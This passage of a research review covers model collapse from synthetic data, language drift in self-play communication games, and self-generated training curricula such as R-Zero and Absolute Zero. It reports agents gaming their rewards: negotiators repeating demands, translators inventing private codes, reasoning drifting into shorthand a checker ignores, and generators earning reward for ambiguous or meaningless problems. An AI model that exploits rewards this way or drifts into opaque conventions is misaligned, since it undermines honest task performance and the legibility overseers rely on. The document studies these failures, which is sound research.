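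Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on the simple children's stories in TinyStories. Loss rose with every generation when each model's output replaced the earlier training data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to that data. By the eighth generation of replacement, a model was writing words such as "possibilitant". But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the result concerns fidelity to a starting corpus rather than to human language.

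Accumulation worked less well for images of faces. Test error still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement, and the pictures lost details such as glasses. This loss of detail fits the definition of early collapse, even though accumulation had prevented late collapse.

### Three ways to manage the data

Accumulation takes more and more compute because each model trains on more data than the last. Kazdan and colleagues therefore added a third regime, which keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. They compared it with replacement and accumulation in five settings: fitting bell curves, fitting density curves to points, linear regression, fine-tuning, and pretraining on TinyStories.

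| Regime | Data for the next model | Usual result for loss on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Only the latest model's output | Keeps rising |
| Accumulate | Everything so far | Levels off |
| Accumulate and subsample | A fixed-size sample of everything so far | Rises more slowly than under replacement and often levels off, at a higher loss than under accumulation |

The fine-tuning experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and about 12,500 examples per generation. Again, replacing the data led to collapse, while accumulating it avoided collapse.

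Accumulating data does not always guarantee stability. One of the methods fits a curve by placing a small bump of fixed width on every data point and adding the bumps together. Kazdan and colleagues prove that its loss eventually diverges, though very slowly, even when the data accumulate. The method blurs the curve a little more in each generation, and keeping old data can't remove that error. Making the bumps narrower as the dataset grows prevents the divergence.

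Vu, Reeves and Wenger argue in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (2026) that accumulating and subsampling data best describes how developers update large models. They cite the Llama, GPT and Phi model families, whose developers reuse earlier datasets and add newly collected text. They also study several models that train on each other's published output. In theory and experiments, the models gained knowledge from one another's private data but also became more alike. Likewise, a learner can get something new from a separate generator, but not from sampling its own output.

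### Why a small synthetic share can still do harm

*Strong Model Collapse* seems to contradict these results. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a share as low as 0.1% can have this effect.

The two sets of results assume different kinds of error. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' analysis, a model fitted to the real data generates the synthetic answers, so their errors are random and shrink as each generation gets more examples. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the synthetic answers follow a different rule from the real ones, so a larger dataset only makes the model fit the wrong rule more precisely.

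Synthetic data can halt improvement while doing very little harm, as estimating an average shows. Suppose the real data average 0 and the synthetic data average 1. If a share *p* of the data is synthetic, the estimate of the real average converges to *p*, and its expected squared error can't fall below *p*². With *p* = 0.1%, that minimum is one in a million. If the real data have variance 1, an estimate from real data alone reaches the same error with a million samples. A developer with a thousand samples wouldn't notice the 0.1%, while one with a billion would find that most of the extra data had been useless.

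The order of the training data also affects the error. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) analyses a model trained on each example once, with a small update after each. When real and synthetic examples are mixed in random order, with a fixed synthetic share *p*, the error cannot fall below a value proportional to *p*² times the squared difference between the real and synthetic rules. When all the synthetic examples come before the real ones, the error goes to zero as both datasets grow, even with the same *p*. Under mixing, larger models can have higher error because they learn the wrong rule in more detail.

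This theorem bears most directly on returning to human text in blocks. It supports finishing with real data over mixing the two throughout, but Li and Zou switch from synthetic to real data only once, and the real phase must be long enough for the effect of the synthetic starting point to fade. A repeating schedule with short human blocks has no such guarantee. In the one-weight model from the previous section, ten human steps took *w* from 1 to 0.35, and reaching 0.01 would take 44.

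Li and Zou also measure success only by performance on real data, so a model that forgot everything useful from the synthetic phase could still satisfy the theorem. In their theory, synthetic data helps only if training on it brings the model closer to the right answer in directions that the available real data can't easily correct. Ordinary prose rarely depends on skill at formal proofs or on private shorthand from worked solutions, so both might survive a long block of training on it.

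### How much real data is enough

The theory does not give a single ratio of real to synthetic data. Quentin Bertrand and colleagues, in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on Their Own Data* (2024), studied repeated retraining with a constant share of real data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites this work among results showing that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data, and changes in the size of the training set. A poor first model needs a larger share of real data because its samples already differ greatly from real data.

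Kazdan and colleagues tested whether the number or the share of real examples matters more. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on many combinations of real and synthetic examples. The number of real examples on its own explained 59% of the variation in loss, and the share on its own explained 34%. Both had a significant effect. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,024 synthetic ones reduced the loss. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always increased the loss, and removing the synthetic examples sometimes reduced it more than doubling the real data did.

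Hengzhi He, Shirong Xu and Guang Cheng (2025) derived an exact weight for a case in which real data keep arriving. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists their work among proofs that mixing in real data mitigates collapse. The simplest version estimates a mean. Each generation receives *n* new real samples and *n* samples from the last model, and gives the real average weight *w* and the synthetic average weight 1 − *w*. If *V* is the variance of the last estimate and σ² the variance of a single sample, the next estimate has variance

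*w*²σ²/*n* + (1 − *w*)²(*V* + σ²/*n*).

Setting this equal to *V* gives the long-run variance, which is smallest when *w*² + *w* = 1, or *w* ≈ 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The variance is then 0.618σ²/*n*, compared with 0.667σ²/*n* with equal weights and σ²/*n* with the new real samples alone.

Synthetic samples help here because the previous model retains information from earlier real data that the developer has discarded. If the developer kept all the real samples, their simple average would become more accurate with every generation and soon outperform any weighting of this kind. The derivation also assumes that the model's errors are random. A synthetic source with a consistent bias should get less weight, so 62% is a poor guide to how much human text a language model needs.

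### A checker in place of real data

Verifying or curating synthetic data can bring information into the loop, as can samples from the original source. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports that sufficiently effective verification of synthetic data can mitigate collapse, a result that Yunzhen Feng and colleagues established in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025). Kazdan and colleagues also cite work by Damien Ferbach and colleagues suggesting that a model trained on its own curated output can move closer to human preferences.

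A checker can make many mistakes and still be useful, provided that it accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. In a simplified calculation, a checker accepts 80% of a model's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, and the next model reproduces the accepted mixture. Each round then multiplies the odds of a right answer by 80/10, or 8, so a model that starts at 30% correct reaches 77% after one round and 96% after two. If the checker accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the model would not improve, and if it accepted wrong answers at a higher rate, the model would get steadily worse.

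The checker prevents drift only in the properties it checks. Suppose 1% of correct solutions use a private shorthand, and the checker accepts them just as often as solutions in plain English. Their share then drifts at random, as word frequencies do in Suresh and colleagues' model. If solutions in shorthand pass 5% more often, perhaps because they fit within a length limit, the odds of shorthand grow by a factor of 1.05 each round. After 100 rounds, shorthand accounts for 57% of correct solutions, even if the checker has never accepted a wrong one.

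### From random samples to selected problems

Training on a generated curriculum differs from these models in at least two ways. Most of the experiments above train a fresh model each generation or restart from the same pretrained one, whereas a learner in self-play keeps its weights between updates, so it may remember skills that no longer appear in the data. When the answers come from executing code, the consistent error that causes strong collapse can be close to zero for correctness but still large for language.

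The biggest difference is selection, because a generator that aims for hard problems favours unusual ones, and a checker or data gate then discards some of them. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* mentions a 2026 finding that biased selection can speed up collapse. Suppose each generation of the bell curve keeps only the half of its samples nearest the mean, as a filter for typical text might. The variance falls to 14% of its original value in a single round, a larger loss than 100 rounds of random sampling cause on average. If each generation instead keeps only the outer half, the variance grows by 86% per round and the curve is 22 times as wide after ten rounds.

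Real data don't counteract selection nearly as well as they counteract sampling noise. The next table uses a fixed share of unselected samples from the original distribution. The random-sampling column assumes 100 samples per generation, and the other two ignore sampling noise:

| Real share | Random sampling | Keep the central half | Keep the outer half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | Grows without limit |
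| 10% | 95% | 11% | Grows without limit |
| 50% | 99% | 54% | 701% |

Using 10% real data nearly solves the problem when sampling is random, but does little against either kind of selection. The growth in the last column stops only if more than 46% of the data is real. In this example, a generator that selects outward causes something closer to task drift than to collapse, because the samples become more varied and less like the original.

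Real curricula probably select less harshly. A problem counts only if the learner sometimes solves it, which limits how far the generator can move in one round, though this limit loosens as the learner improves. If selection widened the variance by only 5% per round, any share of human data above about 5% would eventually stop the growth, and a 10% share would hold the variance at 1.8 times the original. The amount of human data needed therefore depends on how strongly the generator selects, which developers would have to measure in their own systems.

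## Experiments on language drift in communication games

The most direct tests of returning to human text come from communication games. One model sends a message, a second model acts on it, and both usually earn a reward if the action is right. The messages start out in English, and researchers often have a human-written version for comparison, so they can measure language drift directly.

Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used small recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The tasks came from fixed datasets or simple random rules, not from a generator writing ever harder problems. The experiments therefore test whether reward damages language and whether human data repairs it (premises 2 and 3 of the argument), but not whether harder problems do more damage.

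### Negotiating agents that stopped writing English

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, built a game in which two players divide a few books, hats and balls by typing messages. Each player has private values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and both players get nothing if they fail to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues between people and trained a network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers then trained it against a copy of itself, rewarding it for the points it won.

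When Lewis, Yarats and colleagues updated both copies of the model, the dialogues drifted away from human language. Slides for their talk on the work, *Deal of No Deal?*, show messages such as "balls have zero to me to me to me", with the last two words repeated many more times.

They applied two remedies together. They froze one of the copies, and after every four reinforcement learning updates they made one supervised update on the human dialogues. One update in five therefore used human text. Those updates had a learning rate (which sets the size of each step) five times as high, so human text probably had more than a fifth of the influence on training.

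With both remedies, the agent's perplexity on unseen human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues point out that this rise may reflect different bargaining rather than worse English. They don't give figures for either remedy alone, so it's unclear how much of the stability came from interleaving.

Training on human text in one update out of five kept the agent's English readable, but its bargaining still drifted. Its average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 against the frozen model that imitated people, but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against real people. The agent had learned to keep rephrasing the same demand, which worked on the model, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The share of games with people that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 67.3%.

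### A translation game with English in the middle

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) designed a game that makes drift easy to measure. One network translates a French image caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. The first network gets a higher reward when the second assigns a higher probability to the correct German sentence. The reward doesn't measure the quality of the English translation, but the dataset includes a human English caption for every image to compare it with. They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

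Training on the reward raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51 and lowered the English score from 27.18 to 12.38. One trained network wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child", and its partner learned to translate "punk" as the German word for "child".

Most of the improvement didn't require drift. When Lee and colleagues froze the first network and trained only the second, the English stayed the same and the German score rose by about three quarters of the full gain, to 22.37.

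They then added two bonuses to the first network's reward to limit drift. One rewarded English to which a separate language model, trained on Wikipedia articles, assigned high probability. The other, which they call visual grounding, rewarded English that let an image-matching model find the right picture.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
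| Reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Reward and image bonus | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Reward and language bonus | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Reward and both bonuses | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The anchors improved the German as well as the English, so keeping the language human did not reduce task performance here. But this game makes that result more likely, because the second network had already learned to translate real English, and an accurate English caption contains nearly everything needed for the German one. Ordinary English may not be as useful for working through a long proof.

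With the language bonus alone, the network's English was slightly more probable under the language model than with both bonuses, but it matched the human captions less well. The network overused common tokens such as quotation marks. A developer who tracked only fluency would have chosen this version, even though it had drifted further in meaning.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, separated three kinds of language drift and proposed a measure for each:

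- Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar. They measured it by the probability of a message under a language model.
- Semantic drift is a mismatch between the words and what they literally describe. They measured it with a model that also sees the image.
- Pragmatic drift occurs when a person would interpret a message differently from the speaker's trained partner. They estimated it by how much better the partner does than human listeners.

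In their game, a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick it out. The next table gives success rates on pairs of similar-looking scenes, where guessing is right half the time. Every speaker except the caption model in the first row learned from the game together with its listener.

| Speaker's training | Success with trained partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
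| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Game reward only | 98% | 50% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward mixed, with equal weight | 90% | 69% |
| Captions, then frozen; reward trains only the choice among 20 drafts | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that learned only from the reward communicated almost perfectly with its partner but was useless to people. Mixing in human captions or adding a KL penalty reduced the damage, but speakers trained either way still did worse with people than the caption model that had never played the game. The only speaker in the table that beat the caption model learned from the reward without changing any of the weights that generated its English. These results suggest that mixing in human captions doesn't fully prevent drift, at least in a network this small.

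Pragmatic drift can occur even in perfect English. Lazaridou and colleagues had a speaker choose among captions that people had written, then used the reward to train more and more of the other parts of both the speaker and the listener. The speaker's success rate with its partner rose from 88% to 96%, while its success rate with people fell from 92% to 88%. In one game the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the partner still picked the right one because the two had attached some extra meaning to the phrase. Training on more human captions would do little to fix this, since people had already written every sentence. The speaker would need feedback from people, or from a listener that doesn't adapt to it.

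Training with a fixed listener raised the score with people from 69% to 75% for the speaker with the KL penalty, but lowered it from 71% to 68% for a speaker that mixed in captions at a lower weight.

### Comparing schedules for human data and self-play

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, used two games to study when to train on human data and when to train by self-play. In the first, a speaker describes an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, and a listener tries to reconstruct it. The target language is artificial, with one word for each value. In the second, the speaker describes a photograph in English and the listener has to find it among ten.

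They compared several schedules:

- self-play until it stops helping, then human data
- human data, then self-play
- a random choice at each step between a human update and a self-play update
- human data first, then alternating blocks of self-play and human data
- the same alternating blocks, with the speaker frozen either throughout or at random

Starting with human data worked best. A small version of the first game, with one property and ten words, shows why. Suppose the human examples cover four of the words. If training starts with them, self-play can assign the other six words to the six remaining values, because the players need a different word for each value. If self-play comes first, the players invent a complete code of their own. The human examples then correct only four entries, so some values end up sharing a word and the code stops working. This is a good reason not to leave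 human language until the end, although a pretrained language model has already learned it first.

In the photograph game, training on human data and then only on self-play did much worse than the schedules that kept using human data. With alternating blocks, performance on the human captions usually fell during self-play, then rose above its earlier level in the next human block. Lowe and colleagues plotted this as a zig-zag that gradually moves toward good performance on both the captions and the game. Interleaving also beat training on the human captions alone, with either 1,000 or 10,000 captions, so the human blocks had not erased everything useful from self-play. This is the best direct evidence for premise 3. The result resembles the toy model with two weights, where repair accumulates, more than the one with a single weight.

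The experiment is less informative about how often to return to human data. The schedules that did return differed only slightly, and Lowe and colleagues doubt that their order would be the same elsewhere. The settings they tried included blocks of 30 to 50 self-play updates and 30 to 70 human ones, a far larger share of human updates than the one in five that Lewis and colleagues used. Lowe and colleagues also report each method at the point where it did best on held-out human data, so a later decline wouldn't appear in the comparison.

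The set-up is easier than the full proposal in two ways. The score measures whether the listener understands human captions, so the speaker's English could get worse without directly lowering the score. The human data also came from the task itself, so the models learned the game as well as the language from each human block. Blocks of ordinary documents might restore a model's English without improving its skill at the task.

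Lowe and colleagues got even better results by training 50 pairs of agents from different random starts, then teaching one new agent from all of them. The pairs had developed different habits, which probably reduced the influence of any one pair's private conventions.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tried to preserve English without using human text again after pretraining. They based the method on research into how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. In the translation game it works as follows:

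1. Train both translators on human text. This pair is the first student.
2. Copy the student. The copy is the teacher.
3. Train the teacher on the game for 4,000 updates, which improves its German but lets its English drift.
4. Have the teacher translate French captions into English, always choosing the most probable next word.
5. Train the student's French-to-English network to imitate those translations for only 200 updates.
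6. Train the student's English-to-German network for 300 updates to understand the new English.
7. Discard the teacher and repeat from step 2 with the updated student.

The short imitation phase acts as a bottleneck because 200 updates are enough for the student to learn the teacher's consistent habits but not all its oddities. The student also starts from weights that still produce good English. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's, so imitation seems to have filtered out some of the drift.

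Lu and colleagues compared this with mixing, where each update combines the game's loss with a weighted loss on human translations. Their starting scores differ slightly from those of Lee and colleagues because they trained their own networks:

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Game only | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| Mixing, human weight 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 |
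| Mixing, human weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Mixing, human weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 |

Giving human text a low weight did not stop the English from drifting, while a high weight limited performance on German. Seeded iterated learning avoided this trade-off, but it scored less than one point higher on German than mixing in human text with a weight of 1.

The procedure also offered no lasting protection. The researchers stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training on the game. Each time, the English score immediately started falling sharply, while the German score kept improving. If larger models behave the same way, developers will have to keep using the procedure for as long as the model trains on the reward.

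Seeded iterated learning did less well with human judges than on BLEU. Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to compare pairs of English translations. When the judges could see the French, they preferred the translations from seeded iterated learning to those from the original network 60% of the time. When they saw only the English, they preferred the original network's translations 59% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the training may have made the translations more accurate and the English slightly worse.

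### Late collapse, and a combined method

The scores in the last table come from the point in each run where the German was best, so they may not show what happens later. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained for 200,000 steps in a follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*. With mixing, the English score suddenly and reproducibly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. A higher weight on human text delayed or prevented the collapse, but could make the German much worse.

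Lu and colleagues looked for a cause in the gradients, the directions in which each loss pushes the weights. For most of the run, the gradients from the game and from the human text were at right angles on average, so progress on one didn't undo progress on the other. Around the time of the collapse, they began to point in opposite directions, as they do in the toy model with one weight. Lu and colleagues suspect a mismatch in the data, because the human text came from translated TED talks and the game used image captions. They have shown that the conflict and the collapse occur together, but not that one causes the other. The result is still a warning for anyone who plans to anchor a specialised learner with general documents, since a short experiment might end before the collapse begins.

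Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, and its French-to-English network still produced sentences that looked like English. But the network got worse at predicting what people write, and it gave human translations a much lower probability than the network trained by mixing did.

The combined method, supervised seeded iterated learning, puts the human text into the teacher's training. The teacher learns from the game and from human translations together, with a weight of 0.5 on the human text. The student then imitates the teacher's output as before and never trains on the mixed loss. The paper plots the results as curves without listing scores:

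| Method | German | English | Probability given to human translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Similar to the others | Collapses late | Highest |
| Seeded iterated learning | Similar to the others | Stays high | Lowest |
| Combined method | Similar to the others | Highest at the end | In between |

The results depended heavily on where the human text entered the loop. When the researchers added it to the student's imitation data instead, training became unstable and never did as well as the combined method, even after careful tuning. Human text also slowed training. A run of 200,000 steps took 24 hours with mixing or the combined method, compared with 18 for seeded iterated learning and 17 for the game alone.

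### Conventions in Diplomacy

Drift can also affect conventions that involve no words. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need each other's help to win it. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they signal through their moves, for example by supporting another player's army.

Self-play is reliable in two-player games such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because it can find a strategy that does not lose on average whatever the opponent does. It has no such guarantee in cooperative games, where many different conventions can work. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, but a driver trained only with copies of itself may learn to drive on the opposite side from everyone else.

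*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) tested DORA, an agent that learned entirely from self-play. DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player version, each kind of agent did well only among agents that shared its conventions. A single DORA among six agents trained on human games did no better than average, and a single agent trained on human games lost badly among six DORAs.

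*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) measured the distance from human play more directly. DORA's top choice matched the human move 29.1% of the time, and a related agent that drew on human games reached 37.8%. The paper's own method adds a KL penalty for moving away from a model that imitates people. If that model gives move *a* probability τ(*a*), and the move's expected score is *Q*(*a*), the agent ends up choosing it with probability proportional to

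τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people play one move 80% of the time and another 20%, and the rarer move would raise the expected score by 0.1. With λ = 1 the agent plays the rarer move 22% of the time, with λ = 0.1 it does so 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 almost always. In the experiments, an agent with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves as well as the imitation model did, and played much better.

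In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this penalty throughout self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. Diplodocus plans as if the other players mostly stay close to human play, but it applies a weaker penalty to its own final choice. This lets it learn moves that people don't make while still predicting that the other players will act like people. Lewis and colleagues had done something similar by freezing the practice partner.

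The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people. The two versions had the highest average scores of all players with more than two games, and came first and third by Elo rating, which accounts for opponents' strength. Bakhtin and colleagues also found that an agent that began by imitating people and then trained without the penalty still drifted away from human conventions. Diplodocus shows that an agent can stay anchored to human play throughout self-play and still do very well against people, though the anchor was a model of human moves and the game contained no language.

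### Self-play with a large language model

The networks in the translation game had a single layer with 256 units, so they had little spare capacity to learn a new skill without disturbing the old one. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) returned to the negotiation game with GPT-3.5, a far larger model already trained on a great deal of human text. In each of ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues that scored above average. They used no human dialogues, frozen partner or KL penalty.

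The experiments also varied the reward. In the original version, each player keeps its own points, up to 10. In the cooperative version, both players receive the sum of their points, up to 19.

| Game and partner | Score before self-play | Best score after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, with a copy | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative, with people | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Original, with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 |
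| Original, with people | 0.8 | 4.9 |

These results are nearly the opposite of what Lewis and colleagues found. The gains carried over to play with people, and in the cooperative game the model did almost as well with them as with its own copy, so there was little sign of pragmatic drift. The share of messages that contradicted the facts of the game or an earlier agreement also fell, from 24% to 4% in the cooperative version. Only a third version, in which each player's gain was the other's loss, produced no improvement outside self-play.

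However, this improvement was easy to make. At the start, only 6.8% of games between copies of the model ended in a valid agreement, because the model broke the rules or invented items. After ten rounds, more than 90% did in both versions. Liao and colleagues attribute nearly all the gain to this rise in valid agreements, and found that in the original game with people, the deals themselves did not get better from round to round. Learning to follow instructions written in English puts little pressure on a model to drift away from English.

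The reward changed how the model wrote. When each player kept its own points, dialogues became shorter and vocabulary shrank. In the cooperative game, dialogues grew longer and vocabulary held steady or expanded. Liao and colleagues didn't test the model's grammar or its fit to human text, so they could have missed milder structural drift.

Fine-tuning on just 300 of the human dialogues from *Deal or No Deal?* still raised the score with people in the original game from 0.7 to 4.8, about as much as ten rounds of self-play had achieved. Two more rounds of self-play then raised it to 5.7, and a third lowered it slightly.

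Liao and colleagues suggest three reasons why the model's language didn't drift. Ten rounds may have been too few, better language models may be more robust, and a model that has learned from many people's writing may behave like a varied population of partners. They didn't test these explanations against each other. The first is worth taking seriously because the cooperative score with people had started to fall before the tenth round, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model, mixed languages in its reasoning after longer reinforcement learning.

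## Experiments that train only on generated problems

In the communication games, people had written the dialogues, captions or translations that defined the task. In other experiments, a generator writes every training problem. Researchers often call this training from "zero data", but every learner in these experiments began as a language model pretrained on human text. The experiments show how long such a model can keep improving on generated problems, and which failures appear first.

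### Rewarding hard problems but not impossible ones

The simplest reward for a generator, the learner's failure rate 1 − *p* (where *p* is the pass rate), doesn't work because a problem that nobody can solve earns the maximum reward.

In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed a remedy called PAIRED, which they tried on tasks such as finding a way through a maze. They added a second learner and rewarded the generator with the regret, meaning the second learner's score minus the first one's. The regret is zero if both learners fail in an impossible maze (0 − 0) or both solve an easy one (1 − 1). If the second learner solves a maze 90% of the time and the first only 20%, the regret is 0.7. The generator therefore does best with mazes that are possible but that the first learner hasn't mastered. The method requires training an extra learner, and the generator still gets no reward for a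 possible maze if neither learner can solve it yet.

Most language-model systems assess a problem using only repeated attempts by one learner. Absolute Zero gives a reward of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the learner's success rate, but gives nothing when every attempt fails, so a single success counts as evidence that the task is possible. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − 2|*p* − 1/2|, which is highest when the learner succeeds half the time.

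| Pass rate *p* | Failure rate alone | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In practice, Absolute Zero's reward favours moderately hard tasks, as Zhao and colleagues describe, although its formula gives the most reward to the hardest solvable tasks. The learner attempts each task eight times, and the generator gets no reward if every attempt fails, as usually happens on very hard tasks. If the true pass rate is *p*, the average reward is 1 − *p* − (1 − *p*)⁸. This peaks at 0.65 when *p* is about 26%, while a task with a true pass rate of 2% earns only 0.13 on average.

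*p* also measures different things in the two systems. In Absolute Zero, it is the share of attempts that match the result of running a program. R-Zero generates mathematics questions and has no outside checker, so it treats the most common of the learner's ten answers as correct, and *p* is the share of attempts that match this pseudo-label. A high *p* in R-Zero therefore shows that the learner answers consistently, but those answers may be wrong.

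R-Zero can reward its generator for a badly worded question. For example, the generator might ask how many ways six people can sit around a round table. The answer is 720 if the seats are numbered and 120 if only the order of the people matters. If the learner gives each answer half the time, the generator earns the maximum reward of 1. A question still earns 0.2 when all ten attempts disagree.

### Gains on human-written benchmarks

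Absolute Zero began with one program that returns its input unchanged. The model then wrote its own programs and posed three kinds of task about them: predicting the output, finding an input that gives a stated output, and reconstructing the program from examples. The system ran each program twice in Python and discarded any whose outputs differed. Training on output prediction alone, instead of all three tasks, lowered the final score from 46.8 to 43.3.

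Larger models gained more. Among the versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 specialised in code, the average score across coding and mathematics rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion.

It is less clear that the learners acquired new abilities. Absolute Zero raised the score of the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 39.8 to 46.8. In the same comparison, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of that model scored 46.7 without self-play. Self-play did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning and needed none of its data, but much of the gain may have come from learning to use abilities the model already had from pretraining.

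Zhao and colleagues also noticed that when the learner wrote programs, it often added comments that set out a plan step by step, although comments don't affect whether a program passes. This suggests that a learner may keep using ordinary language where it helps with the task. The researchers didn't measure how clear the comments were or whether their clarity changed.

R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model and repeats three steps:

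1. Train the generator while the learner stays frozen. The reward is the one above, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
2. Have the generator write 8,000 questions and the learner answer each one ten times. Keep the questions on which three to seven answers agree with the pseudo-label.
3. Train the learner for 15 updates on those questions, rewarding answers that match the pseudo-label.

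Huang and colleagues compared this with a version that prompts the generator without training it. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Base model | Before training | Untrained generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

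In R-Zero, training the generator accounted for most of the gain in three of the four models and about a third of it in Qwen3-8B. In Absolute Zero, it accounted for only a fifth. A developer worried about how a reward for difficulty affects the questions would therefore lose a larger share of the gain by removing that reward from R-Zero than from Absolute Zero.

Qwen3-4B also improved from 26.3 to 31.2 on tests of general reasoning, although it was trained only on mathematics. (The paper's abstract gives this model's two gains as 6.49 and 7.54 points, which doesn't match the paper's tables.) Nearly all the general improvement depended on the filter in step 2. Without it, the general score was 26.7, but the mathematics score stayed well above its starting point, so testing only mathematics would have missed most of the loss.

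The approach also works for practical skills. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) used self-generated tasks to train models to call outside software tools. They report a 92.5% relative improvement over the base model's scores.

### Why R-Zero stopped improving

R-Zero's improvement did not last at any model size that Huang and colleagues tested. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. Qwen3-4B improved for three rounds, and then its performance dropped sharply. Larger models started to decline later.

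One likely cause is that the pseudo-labels became less accurate. VentureBeat reported that 79% were correct in the first round and 63% by the third, so by then training rewarded a wrong answer on more than a third of the questions.

A majority vote brings no outside information into training. If the learner gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, each update makes the first answer more common, whether or not it is right. This helps as long as the majority is usually right. But the generator is meant to produce questions the learner is unsure about, and the majority is right less often on those. The judge that Li and colleagues trained on its own verdicts went wrong in a similar way.

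Bad labels probably don't explain the whole decline. Qwen3-4B was still improving in the third round, when 37% of the labels were wrong. A later study found that its questions were also becoming more alike.

### A controlled test of the data gate

R-Zero uses the learner's agreement with itself both to select questions and to score answers, so its results can't show which use causes trouble. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, varied the two uses separately. They trained one Qwen3-4B model in both roles for up to 700 updates. The model's coding task was to predict what a short Python program prints.

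The data gate works much like the check in Absolute Zero. It runs each program twice and admits the program only if both runs finish and print the same output. With the gate off, anything in the right format enters the training set. The generator's reward is the plain failure rate, 1 − *p*, so without the gate a meaningless program can receive the maximum reward.

The researchers also varied what each reward was based on. They calculated the generator's pass rate using either the program's real output or the output the generator had claimed for it. They based the learner's reward on either the real output or agreement, the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer.

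They repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language with 15 operators, such as ADD and MAX. Every valid expression in it takes two whole numbers and returns exactly one, so no problem can be ambiguous. The model started at about 14% on the coding task and 53% on the artificial one. These are the final scores:

| Generator's pass rate based on | Learner's reward | Gate | Coding | Artificial language |
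|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

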